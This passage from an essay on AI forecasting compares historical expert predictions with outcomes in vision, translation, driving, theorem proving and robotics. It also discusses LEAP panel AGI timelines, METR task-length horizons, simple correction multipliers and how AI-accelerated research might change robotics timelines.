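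An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made part of this claim look much too pessimistic. Others had made similar judgements. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said in July 2025 that such a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt named long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles, but added that some of them might soon disappear. In August 2026, three months before the proof, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) still called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

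Narayanan's best defence is that mathematics is a closed domain. The rules of proof are fixed, and a computer can check every step, so AI succeeded where he would expect it to. AI still struggles in open settings. In mid-2026 the best system in *OSWorld 2.0* fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks, which include filing an expenses claim while new emails arrive. No system finished any task that would take a person more than about two and three-quarter hours. Even in mathematics, people still choose most of the questions. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, saying after one set of results that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

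The reported successes are also selective. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems and said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

However, the distinction is much less useful if "closed" covers the Riemann hypothesis. A chess player chooses among about 30 legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any new concept that might help. The rules determine whether a finished proof is correct, but they don't show how to find one, and people had failed to find this one since 1859. The results also undermine another of Narayanan's suggestions, that abstract reasoning may be impossible to learn separately from the older skills of animal brains, since Claude has no body.

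Narayanan was wrong about mathematics, which is a large part of scientific research, but has not yet been shown to be wrong about law or running a company. His idea about verifiers has been more accurate than his general claim about reasoning, since the greatest successes came where a program could check the answer.

### The image-recognition advance of 2012

Narayanan's best historical example is computer vision. People used to cite it as proof of Moravec's paradox, but it improved so quickly after 2012 that they stopped.

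Early researchers expected vision to be easy. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the 2011 ImageNet contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph. They trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and had five guesses per picture, chosen from 1,000 labels. The best program was still wrong on about 26 percent of pictures.

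In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It got about 15 percent of the images wrong, while the next best team's program got 26 percent wrong. By 2015 the best programs got fewer than 5 percent wrong, slightly better than a person who had practised the task.

AI as Normal Technology notes that the main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Researchers had lacked enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. Krizhevsky trained the network for about six days on two graphics cards, each capable of about 1.5 trillion calculations a second. Each card was more than a million times as fast as the computers Moravec's laboratory used in the 1980s, so he was right that vision needed far more computing power.

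Moravec's paradox fits poorly with the order in which machines acquired some skills. Machines matched people at naming objects in photographs around 2015, about a decade before they could do research-level mathematics. Moravec could reply that naming objects is only a small part of what a one-year-old does with her eyes, since she also judges distances, follows moving things and guides her hands. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the paradox harder to test, because a defender can dismiss any perceptual skill machines acquire as not the hard part.

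### Five explanations and four cases

Besides evolution, people have proposed four explanations for why some tasks are harder for machines than others: the amount of training data, whether a program can check the answers, whether the setting is closed or open, and how reliable the machine has to be. The table compares these explanations on four tasks that experts forecast wrongly. Experts expected translation, image recognition and driving too early. They expected theorem proving too early in 1957 but too late in 2016.

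| Explanation | Translation | Image recognition | Driving | Theorem proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | No | Partly | Yes | 2016 only |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Both years |
| Automatic checking | No | No | No | 2016 only |
| Closed or open setting | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2016 only |
| Required reliability | No | No | Yes | No |

Moravec's evolutionary argument explains why driving took longer than expected, because drivers rely on very old skills of seeing and judging movement. It explains the early optimism about vision, but not why machines learned to name objects before they could do research mathematics. It doesn't fit translation, because language evolved recently, yet machines took about four decades longer to translate than the RAND panel expected. It also can't explain why forecasts about reasoning from 1957 and 2016 missed in opposite directions, since the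 evolutionary age of reasoning was effectively the same in both years.

The availability of training data explains the errors best. Translation improved when researchers could use millions of sentences that people had already translated, and image recognition improved when they had enough labelled photographs. Driving fits this explanation less well. Companies recorded millions of ordinary miles but few examples of the rare situations that cause trouble.

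In 1957 there was almost no digital text to learn from, so a program had to search for proofs. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic, but these proofs were short. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step proofs and $10^{20}$ possible 20-step proofs. Models trained on text can avoid most of this search by guessing which steps are promising. The text was already on the web in 2016, but few of the researchers surveyed seem to have expected models to learn so much from it. Data is only part of the explanation, because using it also took far more computing power than anyone had in the 1990s.

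Automatic checking helps mainly with theorem proving. When AI settled the Jacobian conjecture one Sunday in July 2026, somebody had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). Checking also lets people discard failed attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt has a better than 99.99 percent chance of finding at least one in 1,000 attempts. But programs could check simple proofs in 1957 too, so automatic checking doesn't explain Simon's error. Translation and image recognition improved without an automatic check, because people supplied the correct answers in advance.

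The difference between closed and open settings explains the error about translation well. Forecasters underestimated how much harder ordinary language would be than the tiny vocabulary of the 1954 demonstration. The difference also explains driving, since Waymo succeeded first in a mapped area with good weather. ImageNet was only partly closed, because its labels were fixed but its photographs came from all over the web. The rules of proof were as fixed in 1957 as in 2016, so the difference explains only the later error about proof.

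**Required reliability** matters most for driving, because an error can cause a crash that can't be undone. It doesn't explain why translation and image recognition took so long, since people tolerate clumsy translations and mislabelled photographs. A mathematical proof must be entirely correct, but a program can discard failed attempts until it finds one that is.

Reliability can make a capable machine look much closer to useful than it is. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers a simple model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If $T_{50}$ is the length of task it completes half the time, the length it completes with probability $q$ is

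$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

Under Ord's formula, a system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of only about nine minutes 99 percent of the time. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 would make the tasks about three times shorter, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that they were about five times shorter in METR's data.

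METR also found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions, but only about every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving system. This difference fits almost every explanation, because software and mathematics have plenty of text, answers that programs can check and fairly closed settings, while driving is dangerous, depends on perception and takes place in an open setting.

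Comparing running with folding laundry tests the explanations better, because both are physical. Animals have moved on legs for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than they have done skilled work with their hands, so running should be harder for machines if the evolutionary argument is right. But robots outran people in 2026 and still fold laundry slowly. Engineers can simulate running fairly accurately, let thousands of virtual robots practise at once and detect every fall automatically. Cloth is much harder to simulate, and a neatly folded shirt is harder to define than a fall. Progress on these two skills therefore matches the availability of training data and automatic checking rather than evolutionary age.

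## How should the record change today's AI timelines?

Past errors can help correct today's forecasts only if similar errors are likely to recur. The availability of training data and of automatic ways to check answers explains many of the old errors, and both can change within a few years. Forecasters have also learned from some of their mistakes. The record therefore supports modest corrections that differ by kind of task rather than one shift applied to every date.

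### What the LEAP panel expects

The fullest source of current forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute questions 339 experts every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel also has 60 superforecasters, who earned the name by forecasting world events accurately. Members of the public answer many of the same questions.

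The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

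People can easily misread the 2050 date as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. An 80 percent chance that it arrives at all, multiplied by a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives only 40 percent. On these figures the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. (This combines medians from different people, so it is approximate.)

The institute also asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it would exist. A similar design caused trouble in the first wave, when panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first presented as a 23 percent chance of the scenario. But a panelist who expects 23 percent of colleagues to choose that scenario may think it very unlikely that most of them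 will. The institute revised its report after readers objected in the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

One of LEAP's early forecasts already looks much too cautious. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts gave a 20 percent chance of this happening by 2030, according to Victoria Bazir's summary on the website Aigazine. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the report appeared. The 2030 forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

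Panelists have since raised their expectations slightly. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that places credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among those who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How long a task can AI finish?

LEAP's most useful question for checking forecasts quickly concerns METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. An AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

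$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50 percent, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, not the odds on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR pays don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is what a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much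 less.

LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80 percent horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year one would reach eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In under three weeks, AI had made nearly all the progress that the median expert had expected to take more than eight months.

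On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is still about a fifth as long, the 80 percent horizon is now around eight hours. The experts' forecast would then have been about four years too late and the superforecasters' about two. However, METR changed its tasks between the forecast and this result, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a strict grader might wait for a direct measurement.

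The experts' two answers also don't fit together well. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months, METR's older estimate of the trend. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert said 2030, which makes sense only if progress slows soon.

### The slowest task sets the date

LEAP covered robotics in another wave, but its AGI date doesn't depend on robots because the definition leaves out physical work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes every task, so it arrives only when machines have mastered the last one:

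$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

In this formula, $T_i$ is the year machines master task $i$. A machine that can run a company, prove theorems and write software is not HLMI if plumbers are still better at fitting boilers.

The chance that machines master every task on a list by a given date can be far lower than the chance that they master any particular task on it. Suppose machines have even odds of mastering each of three hard tasks by 2040. The chance that they master all three by then is 12.5 percent if progress on each is independent, but 50 percent if one breakthrough would bring all three. Forecasts of HLMI depend heavily on whether the forecaster expects a general advance or separate solutions for each kind of work.

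AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so machines could automate it without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation of the company's research plausible by the end of 2027. Someone could accept that date and still consistently expect HLMI in 2060.

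| Milestone | Physical work included? | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research at Anthropic | No | End of 2027 (Todd) |
| AGI by LEAP's definition, if it arrives before 2100 | No | 2050 (LEAP experts) |
| HLMI | Yes | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |

The last two dates are in the wrong order, since HLMI is much harder than LEAP's AGI but the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it slightly sooner. The groups differ, since LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists. The questions also differ, since the AI researchers didn't have to predict whether a panel would agree. But the researchers' date should probably have been later if they had given much weight to physical work, so few of them may have been thinking of jobs like plumbing.

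### A correction for each domain

A forecaster can use the 2016 survey to correct new forecast dates. The simplest examples are the Putnam competition, for which the forecast was far too late, and laundry folding, for which it was clearly too early.

The correction starts with the horizon ratio $r$. It uses logarithms so that ratios of 2 and 0.5 count as equal errors. Halving the logarithm moves the correction towards zero, which seems wise because the cases are few and related. This is the same as multiplying the new wait by the square root of the ratio:

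$$\text{corrected wait} = \text{forecast wait} \times e^{\frac{1}{2}\ln r} = \text{forecast wait} \times \sqrt{r}$$

| Step | Putnam competition | Laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast wait in 2016 | 35 years | 5.5 years |
| Actual wait | about 9.5 years | more than 10 years |
| Horizon ratio | 0.27 | at least 1.9 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | −1.31 | at least 0.64 |
| Half the logarithm | −0.65 | at least 0.32 |
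| Multiplier | 0.52 | at least 1.38 |
| New ten-year forecast becomes | about 5 years | at least 14 years |

So if experts now predict that machines will reach a new milestone in mathematics in ten years, the corrected forecast is about five years. For a ten-year prediction about handling soft objects, the corrected forecast is at least 14 years.

Halving is only a rule of thumb. In a simple statistical model, the share of the correction to keep is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is how much the true error varies between domains and $\sigma^2$ is how much of the observed error comes from luck. Half is correct only if $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are equal, and there are too few cases to measure either. Keeping the whole correction would give 2.7 years and at least 19 years, while keeping a quarter would give about 7 years and at least 12.

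Applied to current timelines, the mathematics multiplier would move LEAP's conditional AGI date from 2050 to the late 2030s, and the laundry multiplier would move the HLMI date from 2047 to the mid-2050s at the earliest. The gap between the two dates is more believable than either date, because AGI also requires machines to manage, negotiate and persuade, and success at the Putnam is poor evidence of how wrong forecasts of those skills will be.

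#### Why the correction is fragile

The same method would have failed badly with older evidence. Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion has a ratio of 4, which becomes 2 after halving the logarithm, so a forecaster would have doubled the time in later forecasts of abstract reasoning. In 2016, that would have moved the forecast date for the Putnam milestone from 2051 to 2086. AI reached the milestone in 2025, so the correction would have increased the error from 26 years to 61.

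It can also fail within a domain. In 2022 AI researchers expected a robot to beat the best human runners in 2032. Someone who treated running and laundry as the same kind of physical skill would have delayed the forecast to about 2036, but robots were fast enough in 2026. Forecasters should add the delay only for tasks that share the features that slowed progress on laundry, such as soft materials and scarce data.

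Forecasters may also have already corrected for past errors. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers moved their forecast date for the Putnam competition 24 years earlier. If today's forecasts already include that correction, shortening them further would count the same evidence twice. LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium problems and software tasks suggest that experts still underestimate AI on tasks whose answers a program can check, but both pieces of evidence depend on the same rapid progress in 2026.

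### Trends, and tasks with no trend

Extrapolating a trend avoids relying on forecasters' past errors, and in the 2022 tournament it did at least as well as the forecasters, but it is hard to decide which trend to extend. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the faster pace, LEAP's starting figure of 1.5 hours would have reached about 7.5 hours by the end of 2026, much closer to the apparent result than the experts' forecast of 3.4. The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, but growth had not slowed by November.

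Cotra's 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026 shows that even a careful extrapolation can be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she explains that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent progress looked faster. She gave an 80 percent chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Models had reached the top of that range with more than a month of 2026 left.

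The choice of trend matters more for longer forecasts. Tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, are between five and six doublings beyond tasks that take a working week. AI would be able to do them in mid-2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2030 at seven months.

These dates also assume that each doubling is equally hard, which isn't true even in METR's own data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems fairly reliable, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans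 and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But a trend in software gives little information about other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

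#### Epoch AI's objection

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, goes further and argues that extrapolation fails for tasks AI can't yet do at all. He points to a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which left out answering questions, programming and mathematics. Within a decade, these had become some of AI's most important skills. Forecasts about robots now face the same problem. Scores seldom rise in straight lines, yet a straight line through robots' low scores on household chores could put success decades or even centuries away.

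Erdil would start instead from his earlier argument that AI companies can already afford as much computing as a person's learning takes, and lack only the brain's learning method. Evolution found that method with at most $10^{45}$ calculations, a limit he takes from physics. He assumes that researchers could need any amount from the perhaps $10^{30}$ calculations they have already used up to that limit, with each of the 15 tenfold steps equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Using a thousand times more by 2030 covers 3 of those steps, or 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, but says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher because AI doesn't have to copy evolution's method.

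This argument is a good reason not to give new skills a probability near zero, but it is weak evidence about when they will arrive. Treating each step as equally likely is a choice, and the physical limit could be far above what evolution needed. Moravec also reasoned from the brain's computing power, and he expected robots to clean bathrooms by 2010. Erdil's calculation covers learning methods but leaves out sensors, motors and hands, which robots also need.

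#### Wider ranges and two dates instead of one

The simplest response to this uncertainty is to give wider ranges. If the Putnam and laundry ratios are both plausible for a new task, a ten-year forecast should cover roughly 3 to 19 years, with some chance of a longer wait. This is safer than shifting the date when nobody knows which way the error will go. But such a wide range is little help to someone choosing a career or planning a factory, and it ignores what the forecaster knows about the task.

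Forecasts would be more informative if they gave separate dates for feasibility and deployment, because recent evidence shows a large gap between AI performance on tests and in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks. He found that at 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the real horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

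A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag the test by a year and a half. That assumes both grow at the same rate, but Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October. There is other evidence that ordinary work is harder for models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

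The gap between demonstration and ordinary use could be even wider for physical machines. Brooks argues that making a system work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and the slow spread of driverless taxis supports him. A forecast for household robots could reasonably give one date for a reliable demonstration in strangers' homes and a much later date for ordinary use.

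### Could AI research speed up robots?

Every correction so far assumes that people will keep doing most of the research, which is already doubtful. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

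In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

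$$\text{discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing}}$$

With the same computing power, a two- to threefold speed-up therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate, although people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

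If robots mainly lack a better way to learn, as Erdil's argument suggests, researchers working ten times as fast might find one soon. AI could also write more accurate simulations of cloth, letting robots practise folding millions of virtual shirts. METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so progress in robotics might depart from its past pattern.

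Faster AI research may not bring household robots much sooner, because robots have to work with real objects. Engineers must build hands, wear them out and redesign them, and a test in a hundred homes takes time however quickly AI analyses the results. Computers became enormously faster between 1964 and 2010, and forecasters who counted on this still expected household robots too early. Most of the evidence of faster AI research comes from tasks with clear answers, and the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work suggests the benefit could be smaller for other tasks.

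How much robotics would speed up depends on the share of its development that AI can accelerate. If that share is $f$ and AI does it $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If Cotra's factor of ten applies to half the work in robotics, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast, and if it applies to nine tenths, about 5.3 times as fast. The corrected wait for a task like laundry would fall from at least 14 years to at least 8 in the first case and at least about 3 in the second. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the work in robotics can speed up. If hands and real-world trials take up most of it, the old pattern will probably continue, but if the main obstacle is software, a correction based on 2016 could make robot forecasts much too late.
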